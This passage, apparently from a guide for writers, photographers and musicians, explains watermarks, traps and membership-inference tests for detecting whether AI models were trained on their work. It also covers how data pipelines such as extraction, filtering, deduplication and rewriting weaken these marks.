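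TRACE, introduced in *Leave No TRACE* (2025), needs only text generated by the suspect model. It rewrites documents with a different watermark, SynthID, which is designed to leave the rewriting model's word probabilities unchanged on average. The tester gives the suspect model the beginning of a marked document, asks it to continue, and scores only the places where many words could plausibly come next. *Leave No TRACE* reports strong results after fine-tuning on four datasets, but notes that the test is weaker when answers are short or predictable. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, TRACE detected 36 of the 60 marked sets. The best rule for choosing which words to score varied between models and datasets, so a creator wouldn't know in advance which rule to use.

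| Method | Access needed | Basis for the false positive rate | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list with random keys | The model's top next token at each position | Random draw of the key, but one key can run high | Full rewrite |
| STAMP | Token probabilities | A t-test that gave up to three times the stated rate | Full rewrite |
| Word pairs | Generated text | Proof based on the random draw | A few words in each short question |
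| SPECTRA | Token probabilities | Assumes that an older model responds in the same way | Full paraphrase |
| LexiMark | Token probabilities | Needs matching unused texts | A few words in each sentence |
| TRACE | Generated text | A statistical test on the secret pattern | Full rewrite |

For a model like Llama, STAMP with separate random choices for each article is probably the magazine's best option, because it has worked after a single training pass over a small collection. For a chatbot that returns only text, the word-pair method has the strongest guarantee against false positives, but it may well fail to detect articles that were used in pretraining.

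### What rewriting costs an author

With all of these methods, the published text contains words that the author did not choose. This is true even if the watermark leaves the rewriting model's probabilities unchanged, because the model still rewrites the author's sentences.

Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge STAMP's rewrites of abstracts the researchers had written. Of 40 rewrites, the researchers preferred four to the original and found 24 acceptable as they were. Eleven needed minor edits and one needed major ones. GPT-4 rated 99% of 1,000 rewritten abstracts as acceptable or better, compared with the researchers' 70%, so another model's approval isn't a reliable substitute for the creator's own. Abstracts are also an easy case, because researchers usually care more about an abstract's content than its style.

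Huang and colleagues measured how much of the original wording survived in their exam questions. Green-list rewrites shared only 4–7% of their four-word sequences with the originals, compared with 22–35% for the word-pair method. On the hardest set of questions, a language model rated 82% of the green-list rewrites and 96% of the word-pair versions as keeping the original meaning. The green-list rewrites came from a fairly small model, and a better one might make fewer mistakes.

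Small edits can still be clumsy. In one question about protecting animals' habitats, the word-pair method changed "activity" to "action by people on the planet". The judge found the word-pair versions less fluent than the full rewrites on two of the three sets, probably because an unrelated word is hard to fit into a short sentence.

For a poet or novelist, these changes would usually defeat the purpose of publishing. The boatbuilder loses little if a rewrite changes "do not sand the seam until the sealant has cured" to "avoid sanding the seam while the sealant cures", but a changed measurement or a missing "not" could ruin a hull. The boatbuilder would have to check every sentence and restore the original wording wherever the rewrite introduced an error. Each correction weakens the watermark. If the green list depends on the two preceding tokens, changing one token can affect the scoring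 of that token and the next two.

Some creators can limit the damage by marking only part of their work. The magazine could rewrite its event listings and product news and leave its columnists' essays unchanged. A positive result would then be evidence only that the listings and news were used for training. The marked version must also be the only one that crawlers can find. If the magazine emails subscribers the original article and one of them posts it on a forum, a developer may train on that copy, which has no watermark for the test to detect.

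## Marking and testing images, music and other media

A photographer can hide a mark more easily than a writer can. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high contains three million colour values, and software can alter all of them slightly without anyone noticing. Software can similarly make inaudible changes to sound recordings.

However, most image generators don't learn from those values directly. The developer's software crops or shrinks the picture, and an encoder then turns it into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, reduced the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture to a latent of 16,384 numbers. Other generators turn a picture into a sequence of tokens, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*. A faint pattern in the pixels may disappear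 during this processing. Even if it survives, the model may not learn it, so researchers design marks that a model is more likely to learn.

### Radioactive data

The idea began with classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "sailing boat" and "lighthouse". A classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers called features, and uses a separate set of weights to score how well those features fit each category. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, add a secret feature that the marked pictures in a category share:

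1. Draw a random direction u in feature space for each category and keep it secret.
2. Run each picture through an existing classifier, and adjust the pixels within a tight limit so that the picture's features move slightly in the direction u.
3. Publish the marked pictures with their normal labels.
4. When a suspect classifier comes out, check whether its weights w for each category point partly in the secret direction.

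The last step uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(u, w) = u · w / (‖u‖ · ‖w‖)

If the developer did not use the marked pictures, u is a random direction unrelated to w. The similarity averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For 512 features that is 0.044, so a similarity of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.01. The tester can combine the p-values from k categories by computing Z = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ and comparing it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Ten categories with p-values of 0.1 each give a combined p-value just below 0.001.

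A newly trained classifier will arrange its features differently from the one used for marking. The tester therefore runs unmarked pictures through both and uses the results to convert one set of features into the other.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures. With 1% of the pictures marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴ for one common design and 10⁻⁷ for a larger one. On Places205, a collection of scene pictures, they needed to mark about 10% to get a p-value below 0.001. A test that used only the classifier's loss, not its weights, needed about 20% of the pictures to be marked, and even then the difference in loss was close to zero.

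These were full training runs, but 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 pictures, and the classifiers processed each one 90 times. The test also relies on category weights that an image generator doesn't have. The method's main legacy is the idea that a mark can pass from data into a model. Sander and colleagues later applied this idea to text.

### Marks that reappear in generated pictures

For an image generator, a tester can look for the mark in the pictures it produces. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, do this with a slight warp, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it unevenly. A photographer would use the method as follows:

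1. Generate a random warp and apply it to the pictures.
2. Train a small classifier to distinguish warped pictures from the originals.
3. Publish only the warped pictures.
4. Ask the suspect generator for 50 pictures on similar subjects, and count how many the classifier flags as warped.

Let α be the share of generated pictures that the classifier flags, and β the share of unwarped originals that it flags by mistake. For N generated pictures, the test concludes that the developer used the photographs if:

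√(N − 1) · (α − β − 0.05) > t · √(α · (1 − α))

For 50 pictures and a significance level of 5%, t is about 1.68. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the originals, it has to flag at least seven of the 50 generated pictures.

Wang and colleagues tested this mainly by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on small collections, ranging from five pictures of a dog to about 6,000 of birds. They fine-tuned 180 models on marked pictures and 180 on unmarked ones, and the test classified all 360 correctly. On average, the classifier flagged 91.2% of the pictures generated by models trained on marked data and 5.1% of those generated by models trained on unmarked data. Zero false positives in 180 independent tests would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.7%. The limit is higher here because many of the models differed only in the random numbers used in training.

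The share of marked pictures matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues varied it while fine-tuning on 833 pictures of Pokémon. They also tried a second version of the method, which adds the meaningless word "tq" to the captions of marked pictures and to the prompts used in the test:

| Share of training pictures marked | Generated pictures flagged, ordinary version | Generated pictures flagged, "tq" version |
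|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

The ordinary version fails at 10% and only just succeeds at 20%, where the classifier flagged exactly seven of the 50 pictures. The "tq" version is much more sensitive because the model can associate the warp with one rare word. But it works only if the developer keeps the photographer's captions, and some developers replace web captions with descriptions written by another model. If the photographer put "tq" in the alt text, which describes a picture for blind visitors, screen readers would also read it aloud.

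When Wang and colleagues applied heavy blurring, noise and JPEG compression during fine-tuning, the test for the warp still classified all the models correctly, although the generated pictures got noticeably worse.

The false positive rate is less certain for an unfamiliar generator. The test measures β on real photographs, so a generator that produces distortions similar to the warp could trigger the classifier without having been trained on marked photographs. A photographer could guard against this with the rank test used for text traps. They would generate 100 warps, train a classifier for each, and choose one warp at random to mark the photographs they publish. If that warp's classifier flags more generated pictures than any of the other 99, the p-value is 0.01, whatever distortions the generator normally produces.

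A later method, *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), changes what is in the picture. It marks a picture by adjusting the deepest layer of a diffusion model, which represents features such as a person's age or expression, and then turning the result back into a picture. All pictures with the same secret code get the same adjustment, so a model trained on them should learn it as part of how such pictures look. A separate detector then checks the suspect model's output for the mark and reads the code.

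Li and colleagues marked 10,000 pictures with an eight-bit code and used them to fine-tune a generator that had already been trained on celebrity faces. Their detector classified 98.57% of the test pictures correctly and missed none from the fine-tuned model. If half of the test pictures came from unmarked models, its false positive rate was about 2.9% per picture. The detector read 95.07% of the code's bits correctly. If errors in different bits were independent, it would recover the full code from about two in three pictures.

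HMARK can slightly change a person's apparent age or make-up. That might be acceptable for a fantasy illustration, but a portrait photographer's clients may object.

Neither method has strong evidence from large-scale pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained one generator on the bird photographs by the standard method instead of lightly fine-tuning it, and the classifier flagged 96% of its output, compared with 6% for a model trained on unmarked pictures, but the training set had only about 6,000 pictures. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in a dataset of a billion would account for 0.0001% of it, and the ordinary version of DIAGNOSIS failed even when 10% of the pictures were marked. These marks are more likely to detect fine-tuning that imitates one artist than training on much of the web.

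### Getty's visible watermark

Getty Images unintentionally tested this on a much larger scale. The company puts a visible watermark on the preview pictures on its websites, and some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with recognisable copies of it. The model probably learned the watermark as a common feature of photographs because its training data contained so many watermarked previews.

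This is good evidence that a model was trained on watermarked Getty previews, because few other pictures contain the company's name in that position, but it is weak evidence that any particular photograph was used. The previews may also have come from other websites that copied them. Getty did not choose its watermark at random from a set of alternatives, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate as they could for a secret mark.

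Getty sued Stability in London, and the High Court ruled in November 2025. Stability acknowledged that some Getty pictures were in its datasets, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, so the case did not test whether a watermark can prove training. Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because it found that the model's weights do not store copies of the pictures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

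The watermarks instead gave Getty a narrow success under trade mark law. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the court found infringement of the iStock mark by version 1 models and of the Getty Images marks by version 2.1. The court found none for version 1.6 or the later SD XL, because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated watermarked pictures with them in real use. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that the court did not accept garbled versions of "Getty Images" as identical to the registered mark, although a similar mark could still infringe if it was likely to confuse people.

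Getty's copyright appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A photographer who copied Getty's approach would need a very large number of pictures with the same watermark and would have to accept that viewers could see it. Developers can also filter out watermarked pictures or train a model not to reproduce the watermark, so its absence from a newer model's output is weak evidence about whether the developer used the photographer's pictures.

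### Testing unmarked pictures

Most photographers have already published their work without a secret mark. They can test it in much the same way as text, but with a different kind of loss. To train a diffusion model, the software adds random noise ε to a picture's latent, and the model tries to predict that noise. If zₜ is the latent after adding an amount of noise t, and f is the model's prediction, the loss is:

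L = ‖ε − f(zₜ, t)‖²

A model tends to predict the noise added to a picture slightly better if it was trained on that picture. The test needs a moderate amount of noise, because with very little the model does well on all pictures, and with too much the picture is no longer recognisable.

In *CDI* (2024), Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues took four existing tests that check whether a single picture was used in training, and tried them on eight diffusion models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test detected an average of only 2.2% of the training pictures. Their own method, Copyrighted Data Identification (CDI), is a form of dataset inference that combines those tests with three new measurements, such as how well the model restores the most important parts of a picture after noise has replaced them.

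Dubiński and colleagues measured how many published pictures CDI needed for a p-value below 0.01. The results for five of the eight models were:

| Model | Pictures in its training data | Published pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| U-ViT with captions, deeper version | about 80,000 | 70 |
| U-ViT with captions | about 80,000 | 200 |
| DiT, 512-pixel version | 1.28 million | 1,000 |
| U-ViT, 256-pixel version | 1.28 million | 3,000 |
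| LDM, 256-pixel version | 1.28 million | 6,000 |

The figure of 70 in the paper's summary comes from the easiest model. The photographer would also need an equal number of unpublished pictures. However, these models had learned from the pictures during full training, so there is better evidence that CDI works outside fine-tuning than there is for the marking methods. CDI also worked on some models when the developer had trained on fewer than half of the suspect pictures.

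Dubiński and colleagues found that larger training sets make detection harder. Some commercial generators are trained on around a billion pictures, nearly 800 times as many as ImageNet contains, so testing even 6,000 pictures may not be enough to detect their use.

CDI gave no false positives when the researchers compared two groups of pictures that weren't used in training, and the average p-values were about 0.4. But both groups came from the same test set. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using a creator's unpublished work or sketches for the comparison. These have the same weakness as a writer's drafts, because a photographer usually publishes the best pictures and the unpublished ones tend to be worse. Łapacz and colleagues generate the comparison set instead, so creators don't need unpublished pictures.

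CDI also requires access that commercial services don't offer. The tester has to feed in a picture with a chosen amount of noise and read the model's prediction, and the full version of the test also needs the model's weights. Without the weights, CDI needed about a third more pictures on average. Because of these access requirements, the researchers expect a trusted third party to run the test during legal proceedings. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for single pictures that uses only a service's image-variation feature, which returns altered versions of a picture. That access is easier to get, but a photographer still can't measure the false positive rate for a particular picture on a commercial model.

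Detection is easier when someone has fine-tuned a public model on a few pictures by one artist. *CGI-DM* (2024) compares the fine-tuned model with the original by removing part of a picture and checking how much of the missing detail each can restore. It was right at least 88% of the time on three versions of Stable Diffusion and a similar model. An illustrator who finds a downloadable "in the style of" model could use such a test, since both the fine-tuned model and the original are usually available.

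Generators that produce pictures as sequences of tokens are less well studied. Shi and colleagues note that most protection methods were developed for diffusion models, so results from one type of generator may not apply to the other.

### Music and other sound

Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, applied similar tests to four open models. Three generate sound from text, while the fourth, FIGARO, writes music as MIDI files, which list the notes to play:

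| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one item | Items needed for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | about 4,000 hours | 0.553 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 MIDI files | 0.517 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | 20 |

As with pictures, tests of single items do about as well as guessing, except on the model with the smallest training set. Proboszcz and colleagues conclude that dataset inference on most of the models needs more samples than an individual artist is likely to have, although a record label might have enough.

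Cutting songs into clips doesn't solve this. A 50-minute album would provide 300 ten-second clips, the length used in AudioCaps, a collection that three of the models were trained on. But the 25 or so clips from each song would share its instruments, singer and production. If clips from the same song had a correlation of 0.2, all 300 would provide only as much evidence as about 52 independent clips. The musician would also need a matching set of unreleased recordings. None of the four models is a commercial song generator such as Suno, which musicians are more likely to worry about.

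A musician could add an inaudible mark to a new track, but like a mark in a picture, it would have to survive an encoder. AudioGen turns sound into tokens, while AudioLDM2 and TANGO work from a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. If the mark is in details that the encoder discards, the model can't learn it. Before release, the musician can run the marked track through an open-source encoder and decoder and check whether the mark is still detectable. Passing this check is necessary but doesn't show that the mark works. To show that, someone has to train one model on marked recordings and another on unmarked versions, then detect the mark only in new music generated by the first.

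### Tracing a generated picture to an artist

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) investigated whether a particular generated picture depends on a particular artist's work. This is different from whether a developer trained a model on that work, so the study doesn't show that detecting such training is impossible. News reports in August 2026 nevertheless suggested that all such efforts were hopeless. According to MIT News, Gizmodo's headline began *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* and went on to say that a new study had found this to be impossible.

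Their test is to remove one artist's work from the training data, generate the picture again with the same prompt and random noise, and measure how much it changes. They repeat this for every artist. If even the largest change is tiny, the picture doesn't depend on any single artist, and they call it unattributable.

Retraining a model without each artist's work in turn would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead built generators from many smaller component models, each trained on a different selection of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every component trained on that artist's work. They chose the selections so that at least one remaining component would still have been trained on each other artist's work. The number of components grows only with the logarithm of the number of artists, so a few dozen can cover a very large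 collection.

They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. The more pictures a generator was trained on, the less its output changed when they removed any one picture, person or artist. To check that the unusual design had not caused this effect, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits and found the same pattern.

Visual similarity can mislead. For example, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape whose closest match in the training data was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the generator produced almost the same landscape, presumably because it had learned the same things from other paintings.

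The result is convincing for the models they tested, although only two of the 24 generators treated each artist's work as a unit. The researchers had put Jones's paintings in the training data themselves, but a model can learn from an artist's work and still produce a particular picture that would have looked the same without it. Artists may still be able to prove their work was used, because CDI looks for small effects across thousands of pictures and a dataset search doesn't depend on the model's output.

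Dai and Gifford also list exceptions. Large commercial models produce near-identical copies of training pictures at a rate of about one in a million, and such a copy can be traced to its source. Their findings do not rule out attributing output to larger groups of works.

Their argument is weaker when they suggest that unattributability might refute "access", which a copyright owner often has to show to prove copying. A developer that downloaded Jones's paintings had access to them, whether or not they affected one landscape. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who concludes only that courts will need other methods to decide whether a similarity is due to copying or coincidence. It is not yet known whether the same effect occurs in large language models.

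The study is more of a problem for services that promise to credit or pay artists for each generated picture or song. Dai and Gifford tested only pictures, but they expect other kinds of models to behave similarly, because the cause is repetition in the data. A musician offered such a service could ask its operator to remove one artist's work from the training data, generate the same song again, and check whether the software still credits that artist. If it often does, the credits reflect similarity rather than influence.

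## What crawling, filtering and training do to a mark

In most experiments on traps and text watermarks, researchers put the marked text straight into the training data. A mark on a real web page has to survive the developer's processing first. Suppose the boatbuilder's site has 120 pages, each with the same trap.

The trap can be lost before processing begins. Common Crawl's crawler downloads a page's HTML without running its scripts, so it never collects a trap that a script adds in the reader's browser.

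### Extracting the main text

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes how the common extraction programs find a page's main text. jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each by features such as its length, its share of links, and how often very common words like "the" and "of" appear. Trafilatura also follows rules, but it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse uses simpler rules about HTML tags and text patterns, which makes it fast.

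A block of 80 random characters contains no common words, so jusText will probably discard it. A 100-token trap in ordinary-looking prose is much more likely to survive, even if readers can't see it, because none of those features depends on whether a browser displays the block. A trap inside a long paragraph will usually survive if the paragraph does.

Trafilatura is more likely to remove hidden text. Its open-source code has included rules that discard elements styled not to display and elements marked aria-hidden="true". The aria-hidden attribute stops screen readers from reading the trap aloud to blind readers, but it can also keep the trap out of the training data, even when the trap is a visible code at the foot of the page.

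Common Crawl also publishes its own plain-text version of each page, which keeps far more of the menus and footers. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares models trained on text from all four sources. Models trained on Common Crawl's version scored 40.6% across a set of benchmarks, while those trained on the other three scored between 44.0% and 44.7%, which gives developers a reason to avoid Common Crawl's version.

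The three extraction programs are free, so the boatbuilder can run them on a marked page and check whether the trap is still in the output. If it is, that is encouraging, but a developer may use different settings or its own software, which could remove the trap. A watermark in the wording avoids this problem because it survives wherever the article's sentences do.

### Lookalike and invisible characters

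The same visible text can have several encodings, and developers often use Unicode normalisation to make them consistent. One common form, NFKC, turns a full-width "Ａ" into an ordinary "A" and the joined letters "ﬁ" into "fi".

NFKC normalisation does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. The lookalike spelling of "larch" therefore survives it, and only a step aimed at lookalikes would undo the spelling. A page with many Cyrillic letters might still fail a filter that keeps only English text.

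Invisible characters are less predictable. NFKC replaces several special spaces with an ordinary space but leaves some invisible characters unchanged, so a mark might lose part of its pattern.

### Quality filters

Filters remove pages or lines that look like spam, computer code or damaged text, and a trap can look like all three. C4's filters, for example, kept only lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop, so they would have removed a random string on its own line. They also dropped any page with a curly bracket in its remaining text, because this usually meant code. If the boatbuilder put 80 random characters inside a paragraph, drawn from a set of 100 that included the opening curly bracket, the whole page would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) of being dropped. Using only letters and digits avoids this.

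Some developers also discard text with a high perplexity. This is a problem for traps, because Meeus and colleagues found that models memorised the strangest ones best. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) argue in *Mosaic Memory* that a filter strict enough to remove traps would also remove useful writing, because traps resemble human text. This is plausible for their own traps, which had perplexities between 90 and 100, but less convincing for the strangest wording, and they left testing it to future work.

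How much a trap raises a page's perplexity depends on how many copies the page has. Suppose the 2,000-token essay has a perplexity of 20, and the boatbuilder adds k copies of a 100-token trap with a perplexity of 95. If the filter's model doesn't learn from the repetition, the page's perplexity becomes:

exp[(2,000 · ln 20 + 100k · ln 95) / (2,000 + 100k)]

One copy raises it only to 21.5, but ten raise it to 34 and a hundred to 73. Spreading the copies over many pages is therefore safer, at least until the developer looks for duplicates.

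### Removing duplicates

Document-level deduplication removes pages that are nearly the same as another page. The makers of SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens, listed every 13-word sequence in each document and compared the lists A and B for each pair:

J = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B)

They treated two documents as duplicates if J was above 0.8, which removed 49.6% of the data by size. A shared trap is much too small to trigger the rule. If two different 2,000-word essays carry the same 100-word trap, they share 88 of 4,088 sequences, so J is about 0.02. But the rule would remove most copies of an article that the magazine had syndicated to eight websites.

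Sequence-level deduplication is a much bigger threat to traps. The RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400 teams removed any exact run of 50 or more tokens that appeared elsewhere in their datasets. Ai2 removed repeated paragraphs from its Dolma dataset, which can catch shorter traps too. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) point out in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that the original traps worked well only when they were 100 tokens long and had 1,000 copies, which this kind of deduplication would easily remove.

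Not every developer does this. It takes more computing than comparing whole documents, and cutting passages out can leave the remaining text incoherent.

### Traps whose copies differ

Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested changing a few tokens in each copy of a trap to get round exact matching. They wrote 100 traps of 100 tokens and put ten copies of each into a book. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books and compared its loss on the original traps with its loss on unused ones.

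With ten identical copies, the AUC was 0.90, and with a single copy it was 0.59. The table shows the results when the researchers spaced the changes evenly through each copy:

| Tokens changed per copy | AUC | Average longest run shared by two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 91 tokens |
| 4 | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 16 | 0.75 | 11 tokens |
| 32 | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

Four changes bring the longest shared run below the 50-token limit and reduce detectability only slightly. If the researchers had placed the changes at random, they would have needed about eight.

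The 2026 study measures what each varied copy is worth. Shilov and colleagues again used ten copies, one of them unchanged, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. If that number is ν, the value of each varied copy is:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

In one run with ten tokens replaced per copy, ν was 6.36, so each varied copy was worth about 0.60 of an exact one. The results for different changes to a 100-token trap were:

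| Change to each copy | Value compared with an exact copy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs swap order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The rows on replaced tokens cover four models from different developers, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The other results come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

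Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Of the three sets of paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most of the original wording and had the highest value, 0.34. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which badly damages the meaning, still gave 0.43. With ten tokens replaced, using words that fitted the sentence instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65.

This may not hold for larger models, as the team acknowledges. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates during training. Paraphrased traps might therefore work better in a large model, although a model can learn the same thing from two texts without memorising their wording.

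Varied copies are also unlikely to stand out, because the web is full of them. Shilov and colleagues took passages that appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama and estimated that each had roughly 4,000 further near-copies. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which use nearly the same text with different names. Removing exact 50-token matches would leave thousands of these near-copies. Removing 20-token matches would catch more, but would probably also remove a lot of useful text.

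The boatbuilder can still use the rank test with varied copies, but must draw the original trap at random before varying it. Scoring only the original is enough, since the 2024 study found that averaging the scores of all ten versions didn't help.

Ten varied copies may not be enough on a real site. In these experiments, the ten copies of each trap made up about 0.01% of a small dataset, which the model processed at the end of its training.

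### Rewriting pages into synthetic data

Some developers train on both the web pages they collect and versions that a language model has rewritten as clearer prose, summaries, or questions and answers. Nvidia's public Nemotron-CC dataset, for instance, contains about 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written text alongside 4.4 trillion from the web.

A model asked to tidy up the hull essay will probably drop the 80 random characters and spell "larch" with ordinary letters. It will also reword the text, which removes most of a green-list watermark. An invented fact is the most likely mark to survive. In the Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues trained one model on many paraphrases of invented biographies and another on exact copies. When the models had 8 billion parameters and the biographies were repeated many times, the model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a person's details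 from the name alone.

In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how rewriting affects tests on unmarked text. They call rewriting that hides where the data came from "laundering", but a developer who rewrites pages only to improve their quality causes the same difficulty.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles, and the ordinary loss test separated used from unused articles perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. When they instead trained the model on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the same test on the originals had an AUC of 0.539. Rewriting hid nearly all of the evidence even though each run repeated only 100 texts 30 times, which made the model memorise them very strongly.

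Their solution is to guess the style of the rewriting and test texts in that style:

1. Have a helper model rewrite a few sample texts in each of 23 styles, such as a news report, a recipe or a sermon, and note how each style typically begins.
2. Rewrite the first sentences of some of the creator's texts in each style, give them to the suspect model, and measure how confidently it continues. Keep the five styles with the highest confidence.
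3. Rewrite all of the creator's texts and a held-out set in each of the five styles. Run an ordinary membership test, and keep the style that best separates the two groups.
4. Use the suspect model's continuations to suggest more detailed rewriting instructions, and keep each change only if it improves the separation.

This recovered part of the signal. Across 23 rewriting instructions, the average AUC of the loss test on a Pythia model rose from 0.637 to 0.766. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected 26.2% of the texts used in training, up from 10.7%.

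The method could guess the wrong style and still help. When articles had actually been rewritten as news reports, it guessed a list of frequently asked questions, yet the average AUC across five tests rose from 0.793 to 0.904. The method barely helped when the articles had been rewritten as academic papers, raising the average from 0.525 to 0.546. For sentences that people had rewritten more politely, the loss test improved from 0.687 to 0.751, but another test got worse.

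Choosing the style that gives the strongest result and then reporting that result for the same texts could create false evidence. Li and colleagues checked for this with a model that had not been trained on the texts or any rewritten version of them. They found AUCs between 0.44 and 0.54, which is reassuring, but they report this check for only one model and two collections. A creator should choose the style using half of the texts and run the final test on the other half.

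The method is also demanding, because the tester needs a matching held-out set and, although the paper calls its setting black-box, access to token probabilities.

### Dilution and forgetting during training

Once a text reaches the training data, the rest of the data can dilute its effect on the model. Hubble (Wei and colleagues) measured this with book passages, biographies and exam questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts left out were a fair comparison for those included.

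These are the AUCs of the plain loss test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A refined version of Min-K% Prob did better at 16 copies, with an AUC of 0.813 for the book passages and 0.943 for the exam questions. For a single copy, its AUC was no higher than 0.58.

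The loss also showed memorisation before the model could reproduce a text exactly. For passages from Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss after four copies, but exact reproduction didn't become noticeable until 16 copies.

These results cover copies that reach the training data intact. Wei and colleagues inserted the texts after the base dataset had been deduplicated, and they kept each text within a single training block.

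Timing matters too, because Hubble's smaller models forgot texts they processed only early in training. Developers usually shuffle web pages, which should spread the boatbuilder's 120 pages through a training stage. But many developers finish pretraining on a smaller selection of high-quality material. If the boatbuilder's site isn't in that selection, the model may partly forget the trap during this final stage.

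### One site in 15 trillion tokens

Hubble's results allow a rough estimate for a real site. Llama 3, whose smallest version also has 8 billion parameters, had about 30 times as much training data as the larger Hubble models. If the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the data, then:

equivalent copies in Hubble = copies on the site / 30

The boatbuilder's 120 copies would be equivalent to four, and the AUC at four copies was between 0.56 and 0.65. The sailing magazine could put a trap in each of its 4,000 articles, which would be equivalent to about 133 copies, more than the 64 at which Hubble's test was nearly perfect.

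Processing would reduce that number. Suppose the crawler, the extraction software and the filters together lose three-quarters of the magazine's copies, and the magazine varies each copy so that it is worth 0.6 of an exact one. Then:

4,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 / 30 = 20

That is still slightly more than the 16 copies that gave AUCs between 0.73 and 0.90. If the magazine used identical copies and the developer removed repeated sequences, only one copy might remain, equivalent to a thirtieth of a copy in Hubble.

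The proportional rule is an assumption, because Hubble compared only two dataset sizes. The estimate may also be too pessimistic for larger models, which need fewer copies.

The same arithmetic is much less encouraging for watermarks. If the magazine's articles average 1,500 tokens, its whole archive is 6 million tokens, or 0.00004% of 15 trillion. The last column shows how many tokens would match each experiment's share:

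| Experiment | Share of training tokens | Result | Same share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark, trained from scratch, 8 passes | 0.04% | Clear detection | 6 billion tokens |
| STAMP, one pass | Under 0.001% | Detected | Under 150 million tokens |
| 100-token trap in CroissantLLM, 1,000 copies, two passes | 0.0000067% | AUC of 0.748 | 1 million tokens |
| Typical inserted text in Hubble, 64 copies | About 0.0000013% | AUC of at least 0.996 | About 190,000 tokens |

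The magazine would need 1,000 times as much text as it has ever published to match the green-list experiment. STAMP might need much less than the table suggests, because nobody has measured the smallest share at which it works. A repeated trap needs by far the smallest share because the model learns the same tokens each time, whereas a watermark spreads its effect over many different phrases.

At 2,000 tokens a page, the boatbuilder's whole site is 240,000 tokens, more than the 190,000 in the last row. But only the trap is repeated, and its 120 copies total just 12,000 tokens.

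### Fine-tuning, distillation and deliberate removal

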